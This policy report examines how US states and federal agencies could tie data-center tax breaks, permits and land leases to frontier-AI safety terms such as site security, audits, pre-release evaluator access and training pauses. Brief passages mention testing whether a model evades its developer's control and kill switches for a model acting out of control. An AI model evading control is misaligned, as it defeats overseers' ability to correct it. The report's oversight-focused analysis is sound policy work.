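# Attaching AI safety conditions to data-center approvals and incentives

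## What a data-center project needs from governments, and what a safety condition would add

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers. To build a large one in the United States, a company needs zoning approval, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and it usually wants a tax break as well. Governments have long asked for jobs and investment in return, and lately also for protection of water supplies and household electricity bills. AI safety advocates could ask governments to add a safety condition instead of opposing construction outright. The government would grant the permit or tax break only if the company that trains AI models at the site accepted commitments on the safety of those models.

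### Frontier models and the companies behind a campus

The models at issue are *frontier models*, those at or near the most capable of their time. Lawmakers single them out because of the damage they might do. California's bill, for instance, dealt with incidents that contribute to 50 or more deaths or to over $1 billion in damage, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Laws differ in how they define the frontier. US bills often set a high threshold for training, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS. A federal bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 uses capability instead. It covers any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, high performance on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, as King & Spalding's *From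 Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains.

To train a model, a company feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, all working on the same calculation for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so they work best close together, on very fast connections. The chips and their cooling equipment can draw as much electricity as a city. In 2024, the 1,230 data centers in the top US locations used 10.7 gigawatts, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Legislative Model for Data Centers 2026* (2026). A year later, OpenAI alone announced plans for five sites with 10 gigawatts.

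Suppose someone plans a one-gigawatt campus, equal to about 115 of those 1,230 data centers at their average size. A property company, the *builder*, buys the land, applies for the approvals and constructs the buildings. A cloud company, the *operator*, leases the buildings, fills them with chips and runs them. The *AI developer*, the company that trains AI models, rents computing from the operator and trains its next frontier model there. A safety condition is harder to write than a condition on noise because the county and the state deal mostly with the builder, which has no say over how the AI developer tests a model.

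The campus is hypothetical, but outside companies do finance computing on this scale. In June 2026 a group that included the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom presented a plan to raise about $35 billion and supply the AI developer Anthropic with more than one gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Sometimes the AI developer receives the incentive itself. Mississippi approved xAI for a sales-tax exemption on its data center in Southaven, as Government Technology's *Data Center Projects and the Benefits They Promise the Public* reports, so a condition on that exemption would have applied directly to the developer. Most data-center proposals in Pennsylvania are speculative and have no identified end user, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), so a condition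 on one of them would have to bind an AI developer that has not yet been identified.

### Four levers and who controls them

In this report, a *lever* is an approval or benefit that carries a condition. Four are worth considering, and a single project may depend on several.

The first is the state tax incentive. A 50-state survey found some form of it in 36 states, according to the Kentucky League of Cities' *Data Centers in the U.S* (2025). A common form is the sales-tax exemption, which typically covers equipment, servers, cooling systems and infrastructure, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. The legislature creates the exemption, and a state agency, often the revenue or commerce department, decides whether a project qualifies. Agencies differ in how much discretion they have. Ohio's tax credit authority may exempt a project completely or in part, while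 Indiana's statute exempts qualified equipment once the company has made a minimum investment. Companies want to know whether they qualify before they buy their chips, which can cost more than the buildings that house them. On the one-gigawatt campus, the cloud company buys the chips, so much of this benefit goes to a company that deals directly with the AI developer.

The usual conditions on a tax incentive concern investment, jobs and wages. Pennsylvania's are unusually specific. They require at least $250 million in new investment, at least 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages, and, within four years, at least 50 new jobs that pay 125% or more of the state's average wage, according to Data Center Frontier's *How States Are Rewriting the Rules for Data Center Growth* (2026). But legislators also attach conditions that have little to do with employment. A 2024 Michigan law combines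 a job requirement with standards for electricity and water efficiency, and requires data centers to pay a rate that covers any cost they would otherwise push onto other customers, according to Bernard's *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities* (2025). In 2026, lawmakers elsewhere sought to make data centers pay for new power lines and report their water use, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks at Risk as States Rethink Cost and Impact* (2026).

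Environmental and zoning approvals come next, before construction. A city or county decides whether a data center may be built on the land. A state environmental agency then issues permits for things like backup generator exhaust, water withdrawals and wastewater. Local officials usually negotiate over noise, lighting, traffic, water and contributions to local projects.

Pennsylvania now ties its state permit reviews and its sales-tax exemption for data centers to one set of terms. Under the governor's order of August 2026, a builder planning a data center above 25 megawatts gets its permit applications reviewed as they arrive if it signs a binding agreement on energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment. The agreement contains penalties, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). A builder that refuses to sign must collect every local approval and any water authorization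 it needs before the state's environmental department begins its review. It also cannot get the sales-tax exemption on new applications, as Data Center Frontier points out. The state therefore punishes refusal mainly with delay and lost money, and a builder that can bear both may still build.

Most data-center projects announced in Pennsylvania had not yet reached the stage where a permit condition would bind them. In August 2026, public databases listed more than 100 proposed data centers in the state. Data Center Frontier reported that 58 had been in contact with the environmental department, 15 had applied for at least one permit, and five had every permit they needed for a first phase.

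Different officials handle the grid connection. Before a very large user can connect, the utility, often with the regional grid operator, studies whether existing power plants and lines can handle the extra load and what new equipment is needed. This process is called *large-load interconnection*. The wait for a connection can last years, so builders start early, often before they have a tenant. A state utility commission approves the *tariff*, which sets the utility's terms and prices for a class of customers.

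Here the usual conditions concern money and reliability. Texas generally requires users above 75 megawatts to pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that they control the site, contribute to the cost of connecting and accept supply cuts during emergencies. The utility AEP Ohio makes new large data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contracts for up to 12 years, even if they use less. On those terms, the one-gigawatt campus would pay for 850 megawatts even if half its buildings stood empty. Data Center Frontier describes similar rules in Virginia and Georgia. The reason for all these rules is that a large user imposes costs on other customers, but an AI developer's testing practices have no such obvious connection to the grid.

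The fourth lever is a lease of public land. A federal agency, state or city that owns the site can write its terms into the lease before construction starts. Executive orders in 2025 made federal land available for data centers, and the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains that Congress can decide by statute what to require of those who use it. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes that builders there buy renewable power for every hour of the year and make payments to replace the local taxes from which public land is exempt. In 2025, federal officials also drafted AI safety and security terms for leases of federal sites. The lever's weakness is that a builder that dislikes the terms can buy private land.

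### What counts as a safety condition

A *safety condition* makes an approval or benefit depend on how an AI developer secures, tests or releases its frontier models. On the one-gigawatt campus, the state might exempt the chips from sales tax only as long as the developer lets outside experts test each new frontier model before release.

A safety condition differs from a payment to the host community. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, according to Government Technology, the companies behind several data-center campuses pledged $20 million, half for economic development and half for sustainable development, and accepted a cap on water use and controls on noise and air emissions. A builder can keep these promises by itself, whatever its tenants do with their computers, and the people of Lancaster receive the benefit. The benefit of a safety condition, if there is one, is spread across everyone whom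 a dangerous model might harm, so a county board may reasonably wonder why it should use its bargaining power to get one.

A general law on AI developers applies wherever they train. California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to publish a *safety framework*, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. New York's RAISE Act likewise places its duties only on AI developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered the companies that supply the computing, according to CSIS. A safety condition, by contrast, is a bargain that a company can decline. It binds only a company that wants something from a government, and only for as long as the company wants it.

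Two bills that Senator Warner proposed in July 2026 each contain half of such a bargain. One would require AI developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The other would generally stop AI data centers without green-building certification from immediately deducting much of the cost of new equipment from their federal taxable income. A safety condition would link a data center's tax treatment to the testing of the models inside it, which neither bill does, according to King & Spalding's account of them.

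Companies already do some of what a condition might require, but voluntarily. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In Duball's view, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the safety plan that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 keeps the United States on a self-regulatory course. A condition could give companies something to lose if they break such promises.

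A *moratorium*, finally, is a temporary ban on approving or building data centers. It applies to all companies regardless of how careful they are, so a company can't get approval sooner by testing its models better. In April 2026, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium because it had no exception for a $550 million project in the town of Jay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If a moratorium can exempt a project for its jobs, it could in principle also exempt one whose AI developer accepts safety terms, and it would then work much like a condition.

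### Why now, and whether anyone has tried it

The idea arises now because approvals have become harder to get and politicians are deciding what to require in return. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio paused tax incentives for data centers in 2026, according to MultiState, and New York began withholding some permits for the largest sites. On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). At least six places banned construction (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). The most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, which is one-fortieth of the invented campus's demand. Among 34 newly elected governors, 94% support regulation or restrictions and 35% support bans or moratoriums (Data Center Watch,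 *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). Many of them have yet to settle on their demands. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, is discussing disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support and protection for ratepayers (Associated Press, *AI Data Centers Took a Beating*, 2026). OpenAI's pledges to host communities address mostly the same issues (Bass, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, 2026).

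Three web searches and one news search found no US state or local approval that carries a condition on frontier-model safety. The searches did not cover the text of local ordinances or development agreements, so a county contract could still contain such a condition. Nondisclosure agreements could keep it from public view. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed such agreements, according to the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026).

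Still, the broader surveys show no sign of such a clause. Bernard reviewed more than 300 state and federal bills in August 2025 and sorted them under headings such as fees, environment, incentives and grid capacity. No heading concerns model safety, though the "regulation" heading is broad enough to include an isolated safety provision, and the review predates the 2026 bills. The AI Now Institute set out to collect the strongest demands that opponents of data centers could make. Its local recommendations on harms from AI cover algorithms in public agencies, surveillance, automated pricing and government purchasing, but include no terms for a company that trains frontier models at the site.

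Pennsylvania's order comes closest in form to an AI safety condition. It combines a binding agreement with faster permits and a tax exemption, and its standards require the builder to provide information on the data center's end users, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). State officials could therefore learn which AI developer will use a campus, but the order doesn't require information about the models that developer trains there.

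## What to ask for, and the 2025 federal lease terms as a model

Advocates drafting a safety condition can start from existing language. On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for data centers and set safety and security terms for the leases. President Trump revoked it six months later, apparently before any company had signed a lease. The order is still the closest precedent, and advocates can learn as much from its gaps as from its terms.

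### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each. On each site, a company would build a data center powerful enough to train a model that roughly matched the best of its time. Companies competing for the land would describe the training they expected to take place there and how they would control access by people and equipment.

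Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the leases. Six covered things like construction dates, clean electricity, costs and American-made chips, and the other four covered the AI models and the companies behind them.

Term (iv) required companies to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards would protect buildings, equipment and *model weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. The order left the choice of standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its US AI Safety Institute, a small office that tested models and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

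Under term (v), the company that owned or operated the data center would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations. These would assess risks to national security and other significant risks from any model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site. The wording was broad enough that it would have covered a model that a company trained in Texas and only ran for customers from the federal site.

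Term (vi) required companies to report who was investing in the data center and in the models on it, and to limit the role of any investor the departments objected to on national-security grounds. Term (vii) required them to work with the government on recurring assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security. They also had to offer the government those models for national-security work, on market terms or better.

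Term (v) required a company to sign an agreement to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations," but none of the lease terms made a model's release depend on a test result. The term set no deadline for showing the institute a model, no level of danger that would count as failing, and no consequence for failing. A company could have cooperated fully, received an alarming report and still released the model immediately.

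The order did call for penalties on one related subject, hardware security. Section 4(i) directed the Defense Department to write regulations, with appropriate penalties, on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, and directed the Energy Department to impose much the same requirements. So the government could have punished a company for failing to protect its hardware, but the order included no comparable penalty for releasing a model that had done badly in an evaluation.

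Another problem was that the order placed the evaluation duty on a data center's owners and operators, even though it allowed one company to own the site, another to operate it and others to work there. On the hypothetical one-gigawatt campus, the cloud company would have signed an agreement about testing its customer's models. Unless the customer had separately agreed to hand them over, the cloud company might have had nothing to give the institute.

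### The revocation, and the federal sites that followed

Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order still provides for building on federal land but drops the terms about models. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites and allows the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. Its closest equivalent to a security term makes the military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which refers to protecting bases and the people on them.

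Biden's order had called for winning proposals to be selected by June 30, 2025, but the Energy Department was still choosing sites then. It had listed 16 possible locations in April, and it picked four of them on July 24, the day after the revocation, according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025). It asked companies for proposals only between September 9 and October 31, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so it can't have leased any of the four sites under Biden's terms. A search found no Defense Department lease under the order. The order shows that a government can draft such terms, but not whether companies would have accepted them.

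Public accounts of the later sites are mostly about electricity, jobs and investment. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a ten-gigawatt data center at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. WTOP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center* (2026) describes gas plants, $4.2 billion of grid upgrades and Japanese funding, and mentions no terms on AI models. In July 2026 the government chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for a one-gigawatt data center, the same size as the invented campus. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that any lease there depends on "safety and security reviews", but these could cover only the site. The leases may contain security terms that the announcements leave out.

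In July 2026, the Energy Department selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center at the Paducah site in Kentucky. Brookfield was still in talks with the companies that might use it, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). As with Pennsylvania's speculative projects, a government that waited to learn who the AI developer was before setting conditions might already have promised the land.

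### A bigger trade: Special Compute Zones

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a larger bargain in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. The federal government would choose regions where companies could quickly build groups of computers drawing at least five gigawatts. It would speed up permits, move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues, and lend money for new kinds of power plant. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to security strong enough to resist the best state-backed hackers.

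Fist argues for the trade on the grounds that competition leads AI developers to spend too little on security. The public would lose a great deal if an adversary stole a powerful model, but a company that spends the money and time to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind one that doesn't. A faster permit could make up for that money and time, making security a sensible commercial decision.

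The same reasoning applies to testing, which also delays a developer while its competitors move ahead. But a condition works only if the benefit is worth more to the developer than the delay. A competitor that builds outside the zone avoids the delay, so developers will accept only weak security conditions from a government that has little to offer.

That is roughly what Fist thinks went wrong with Biden's order. He has three criticisms. The order had no full plan for speeding up permits on federal land or relieving shortages of power equipment. It allowed only clean energy, although he expects natural gas to supply much of the power in the near term. And its security requirements were too weak to stop adversaries from stealing American models. The first two amount to saying that the government offered too little and asked for too much. Companies would have paid for clean power, made spare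 computing available to startups, sought out American chips and accepted evaluations, all in exchange for access to land. An advocate who adds a safety term to a state incentive that already carries demands about wages, water and electricity could run into the same problem.

Fist's own terms are narrower than Biden's because they don't include any evaluation of what a model can do. They cover theft, sabotage and tampering with hardware, which the government would help prevent by screening staff and hiring experts to attempt break-ins. A developer could satisfy all of them and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The proposal would also speed up construction partly by avoiding ordinary environmental review, so residents near a zone would bear some of the burden. That makes it a poor template for advocates who hope to work with those residents.

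### Four questions to ask about any condition

Six of the conditions a government could ask for are worth comparing, listed here roughly from least to most restrictive for an AI developer: site security, incident reporting, a published safety framework, an outside audit, access for evaluators before release, and a duty to stop training.

Four questions help in choosing among them.

- Can an outsider observe whether the company complies? If the state has to take the developer's word for it, the developer can break the promise and keep the tax exemption.
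- Is the duty tied to the site? A developer can move work that isn't. A government also finds it easier to justify a term about what happens on a campus it is approving.
- Does it add to what the developer must already do? Governments have limited bargaining power and shouldn't spend it on duties that exist anyway.
- Can a state agency administer it? A revenue department employs people who can check an invoice for servers, and probably nobody who can tell whether a model has become dangerous.

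The third question has become harder to satisfy since Biden's order, because California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws apply wherever a developer is headquartered. They reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, effectively every major one in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

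The White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, has four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies later agreed on dates for some of these measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A state that wanted to make one of the layers a condition could cite that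 sentence to the companies that signed the accord.

| | In effect | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish it and comply with it | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish it and comply with it | Within 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent dangers | None required |
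| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Publish safety practices | Required | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Not among the four layers | Hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The California and New York entries come from Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois entries come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

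### Security at the site

A security condition would require the campus to meet a named standard for guarding its buildings, networks, chips and model weights. It is the easiest of the six conditions to tie to the site. An inspector can visit the campus, read the access logs and check how the company screens its staff, and a hired team can try to break in. The public can't see much of this because publishing the details would help a thief, so the outside check has to be done by an inspector who can keep them confidential.

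Such a condition could add to existing law by setting a security standard. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights, but a developer could comply by describing weak security. None of the accord's four layers mentions theft of weights. A state wouldn't have to write its own standard. It could refer to federal standards, as term (iv) does, and accept a certificate from a qualified inspector.

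On the one-gigawatt campus, the builder controls the fences and the cloud company controls most of the network, so the companies that deal with the state could meet much of the security condition themselves. But the condition has a limited effect. Once training ends, the AI developer will probably copy the weights to other data centers to serve its customers, and a thief can try to steal them there instead. Security also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model because it has misjudged the danger.

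### Incident reporting

All three states already require developers to report serious incidents, so repeating that requirement in a condition would achieve little. But under the California and New York laws, according to Gluck, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the weights from the campus but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report it under that category. A condition could require a report of any theft or attempted theft of weights at the campus, whatever the result.

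It is hard for a state to check whether a company is meeting a reporting duty, because the state sees only the incidents the company reports. Employees can help by reporting the ones it leaves out. California protects workers who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a technician who repairs servers may not qualify. New York's law has no such protection. A state could ask the cloud company to extend whistleblower protection to everyone who works on the campus.

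Reporting is fairly simple to administer. In California, reports go to the state's emergency services office, and in New York they go to a new office within the state's financial regulator. Another state could have the campus send its reports to whichever agency already handles cyberattacks. A county probably shouldn't receive them, since it would have few people to act on them and might have to disclose them under public-records law.

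### A published safety framework

Anyone can check a framework condition by opening a web page, so an agency with no AI experts could administer it. But it adds the least to existing law. SB 53 already requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, what capabilities it would consider catastrophically dangerous, how it tests for them, how it uses outside assessors and how it decides whether to deploy a model. The RAISE Act requires almost the same document. Any developer that can fill a gigawatt campus probably has to publish one.

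A well-funded startup with less than $500 million in revenue could rent the campus and train a frontier model without being required to have a safety framework. Both laws would still require it to report incidents and publish a basic report about the model. A condition could close that gap by applying to anyone who trains a frontier model there, regardless of revenue.

A state could also try to stop developers from weakening their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if it has promised to halt a release when a test goes badly, California can act when it breaks that promise. But the developer can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A condition could keep the original promises in force for as long as the campus receives its tax exemption, and losing the exemption could cost far more than California's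 maximum fine of $1 million per violation. However, some revisions are improvements, and an agency would have to decide which ones. The framework also covers everything the developer does, so it has little connection to one campus, and forcing a company to publish its views raises free-speech questions.

### An outside audit

An auditor can review information that the public can't see. Audits are also practical for a state agency with no AI expertise, because the agency only has to check that a qualified auditor did the work. New York will charge large developers the cost of running its program, and a state could recover its costs from a data-center campus in the same way.

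Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The first obligation begins in 2028. Because a campus takes years to build, a condition negotiated before then may still not take effect before the law does. The government expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. If a state negotiated an audit condition in 2027 for a campus on a similar schedule, Illinois would have required audits for three years by the time the campus was finished.

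The condition has to ask for a different audit from the one Illinois requires, which checks whether a developer meets its existing obligations. If developers largely write their own frameworks, a developer with an undemanding one can pass easily. The accord has a similar weakness. It sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A state could instead specify what the auditor examines, such as whether the campus meets the named security standard, and require the auditor to send its findings directly to the state. This audit would be tied to the site and would make it much easier to see whether the security condition is met.

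### Access for evaluators before release

A stronger form of term (v) would require the AI developer to give outside experts access to a new frontier model for a fixed period before releasing it. The experts would test whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or evades its developer's control.

No existing law in the three states seems to require this. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly mandates specific tests. Both require a developer to describe its use of outside assessors, which is different from requiring it to give them access. For Illinois, Morrison Foerster lists the duties as disclosure, incident reports, employee protections and the annual audit.

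Developers can choose whether to give the federal government access to their models before release. A June 2026 executive order asks for a month of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days and that the government shortened the period after industry objected. Senator Warner's bill would make a somewhat shorter period compulsory. A state condition could require a month of access for models trained at the campus, and developers that already cooperate with federal testers would find it hard to argue that this is impossible.

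Compliance is easy to check if the condition is written well. The release date is public, and the state can compare it with a letter from the evaluator giving the date it received full access. By contrast, outsiders can't easily judge the federal arrangement. In September 2026, three months after the order, the framework for the reviews was still not public, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

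Tying the duty to the site is more difficult. The largest training clusters already span several data centers, as Fist notes in a proposal on rebuilding.tech, so a developer could do nine-tenths of the training on the one-gigawatt campus and claim the model was trained elsewhere. Term (v) avoided this by also covering models that were only run or stored at the site. A duty that broad would be unmanageable for a cloud company with thousands of customers. A state could limit the duty to frontier models trained wholly or partly at the campus.

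A condition triggered by public release would also miss internal use. A developer may use its best model internally for months, to write software or do research, before offering it to customers, and may never release some models. The drafters should therefore also require access before the developer begins substantial internal use of a model.

Hardly any state agency could do the testing, though New York may become an exception. It has opened a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review developers' frameworks, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Other states would have to rely on that center, the federal one or private evaluators. They should approve more than one evaluator, rather than depend on a single federal office as Biden's order did, because a tax exemption may last through several presidents who disagree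 about what that office is for.

Access alone still has the weakness of term (v), because the developer can ignore what the evaluators find. A state could also require the developer to wait for the evaluators' findings and publish a response before releasing the model. No one could veto the release, but the developer would have to explain publicly why it thought the evaluators were wrong or the danger was acceptable.

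### A duty to stop training

The strongest condition would require the AI developer to stop training a model when a test finds a specified danger, and to resume only after fixing it. Neither the three state laws nor the accord goes that far. New York's governor is considering an addition to the RAISE Act that would require *kill switches*, mechanisms for isolating or shutting down an advanced model that acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A kill switch would be useful in an emergency, but requiring one wouldn't oblige a developer to stop training because of a test result.

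So the condition would add a great deal, but it does badly on the other questions. An outsider could monitor the campus's electricity use, but a campus that has stopped training can draw nearly as much power by using its chips to serve customers. The state would need access to the operator's records to tell the difference. Even if training did stop, the developer could copy the unfinished model to another campus and continue there, so the danger would remain.

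The agency's officials would probably also be reluctant to order a pause on the strength of a disputed test, because they would be risking a great deal of someone else's money. Brookfield expects about 70% of the $100 billion at Paducah to go on equipment, or roughly $39 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, each gigawatt of it loses about $21 million in value a day. The real cost of a pause would be lower, because the chips could do other work, but it would still be large. A developer would fight the order, and most states have nobody who could defend it on technical grounds. The duty makes more sense in a national law that applies at every campus and gives the decision to an agency with its own evaluators.

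### What a state might ask of the one-gigawatt campus

A reasonable first request would cover site security, an audit and access for evaluators. The cloud company would meet a named security standard and report any theft or attempted theft of model weights within 72 hours. An independent auditor would check the campus every year and report to the state. The AI developer would give an approved evaluator a month of access to any frontier model trained wholly or partly at the campus, wait for the findings and publish a response before releasing the model or putting it to substantial internal use.

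The cloud company could promise most of the security terms without help from its customer, the AI developer, so those terms are easier to obtain. The evaluation term would be harder to negotiate because it needs the developer's agreement, but it is the only part of the request that could change a developer's mind about releasing a dangerous model.

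## Attaching the condition to state tax incentives

The sales-tax exemption affects the AI developer more directly than most other levers, because much of the benefit goes to the cloud company that supplies the developer. The exemption can also last for decades, which gives the state a reason to keep checking on the campus long after construction ends. But several states paused or cut their exemptions in 2026, so the exemption may be gone by the time advocates have drafted a good condition for it.

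### How the exemption works

A tax-incentive statute sets out who qualifies and which purchases are exempt from tax. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Data center investment*, a new data center qualifies if its operator and tenants together invest at least $250 million within 60 months and create at least 20 well-paid jobs. They can then buy servers, software, cooling systems and building materials tax-free.

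The company applies to the state's commerce department and signs a memorandum of understanding. This agreement sets the investment and job targets, the deadline for meeting them, the repayment terms and the length of the exemption, which can be up to 20 years. The department then issues a certificate. The company gives a copy to its equipment suppliers, who then charge it no sales tax.

Tenants can get their own certificates. Under a rule published by the Illinois General Assembly, a tenant first signs an agreement with the data center, and the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity acknowledges it. By the end of 2025 the state had issued 34 certificates to owners and operators and 91 to tenants, according to the department's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*. If the one-gigawatt campus were in Illinois, the property company would hold one certificate and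 the cloud company another. The AI developer would hold none, because it rents computing and buys no equipment.

Companies usually start saving money before they have kept their promises. Virginia, for example, lets them use the exemption before they reach their investment and job targets, according to the Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet*. Companies also save each time they replace equipment. If the cloud company replaces its chips every five years, a 20-year certificate can cover the original set and three replacements. Washington State recently ended the exemption for replacement equipment at existing data centers but still exempts new data centers, according to TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit'*.

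### Terms that legislatures already attach

Illinois and Minnesota attach labor and environmental conditions to their data-center tax incentives, in addition to requiring jobs and investment. An Illinois data center must use a *project labor agreement*, a contract with unions that sets the terms of construction work. Within two years of opening, it must also be carbon neutral or earn a green-building certificate. Minnesota requires a large data center to pay construction workers the prevailing wage and to earn a green-building certificate within three years (Eleff and Williams, *Data Centers*, 2025). In return, Minnesota's exemption lasts 35 years.

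Both states rely partly on companies to show that they have complied. In Illinois, a company submits proof that it has met one of the seven green-building and energy standards listed in the statute, or another that the department has approved. It also hires an independent accountant to check its job and investment figures and report to the department. In Minnesota, a company must certify that it has followed the wage rules before the state approves its exemption. If it later misses the green-building deadline, it must repay the tax it saved.

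A safety condition could work in much the same way, with a security auditor in place of the accountant. But no certificate for the safety of a frontier model has the standing of green-building certificates, which have existed for decades and which a revenue official can recognize. The state would therefore have to decide whose judgment to accept.

The state also has to verify compliance. Texas requires a data center to invest at least $200 million and create at least 20 jobs, both of which are easy to count. Yet auditors reviewed 20 of the state's 138 certified facilities and found that six didn't meet the law's requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. If companies miss such simple targets, a state shouldn't accept a developer's unsupported statement that it gave evaluators proper access to a model.

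### Who can add a safety condition

Normally the legislature has to attach the condition, because it decides who qualifies for the exemption. An agency might be able to add one under the existing statute. Illinois's agreements must include "other provisions as deemed necessary by the Department," and an official could try to use that phrase to add a security standard. But the phrase comes at the end of a list about investment, jobs, deadlines and repayment. Judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific items before it, and a company could argue that testing AI models has nothing to do with those items.

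Some governors have tried to move faster than their legislatures. Pennsylvania's governor tied his state's exemption to new terms by executive order. Illinois's governor paused new agreements on his own, and the electrical workers' union objected that "no governor is a king" (Miller, 2026, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*). The next governor can also easily withdraw an order, as Trump withdrew Biden's lease terms.

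Amending the statute is slower but not complicated. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3120* would amend the exemption so that a data center qualifies only if its application describes its water management strategy. A safety bill could amend the same section, but it should require more than a description.

### New certificates and old ones

A new condition can apply to companies that haven't yet signed an agreement. Applying it to companies that already hold certificates is harder, because they may have spent billions of dollars relying on the state's promise. The US Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts, although courts allow some that serve an important public purpose. A company with a signed agreement has a stronger case against the new condition than one with only a certificate.

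Politicians often protect existing deals anyway. Illinois will honor agreements signed before it paused new ones, according to Croke Fairchild's *Governor Pritzker Directs DCEO to Pause Data Center Investment Program Agreements* (2026). When Virginia's Senate voted to end that state's exemption, the governor's office was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments" to businesses that had invested there, the Associated Press' *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026) reported. Washington's cut applies to existing data centers only when they buy replacement equipment. A safety condition could likewise apply only to chips that a company buys after the law takes effect.

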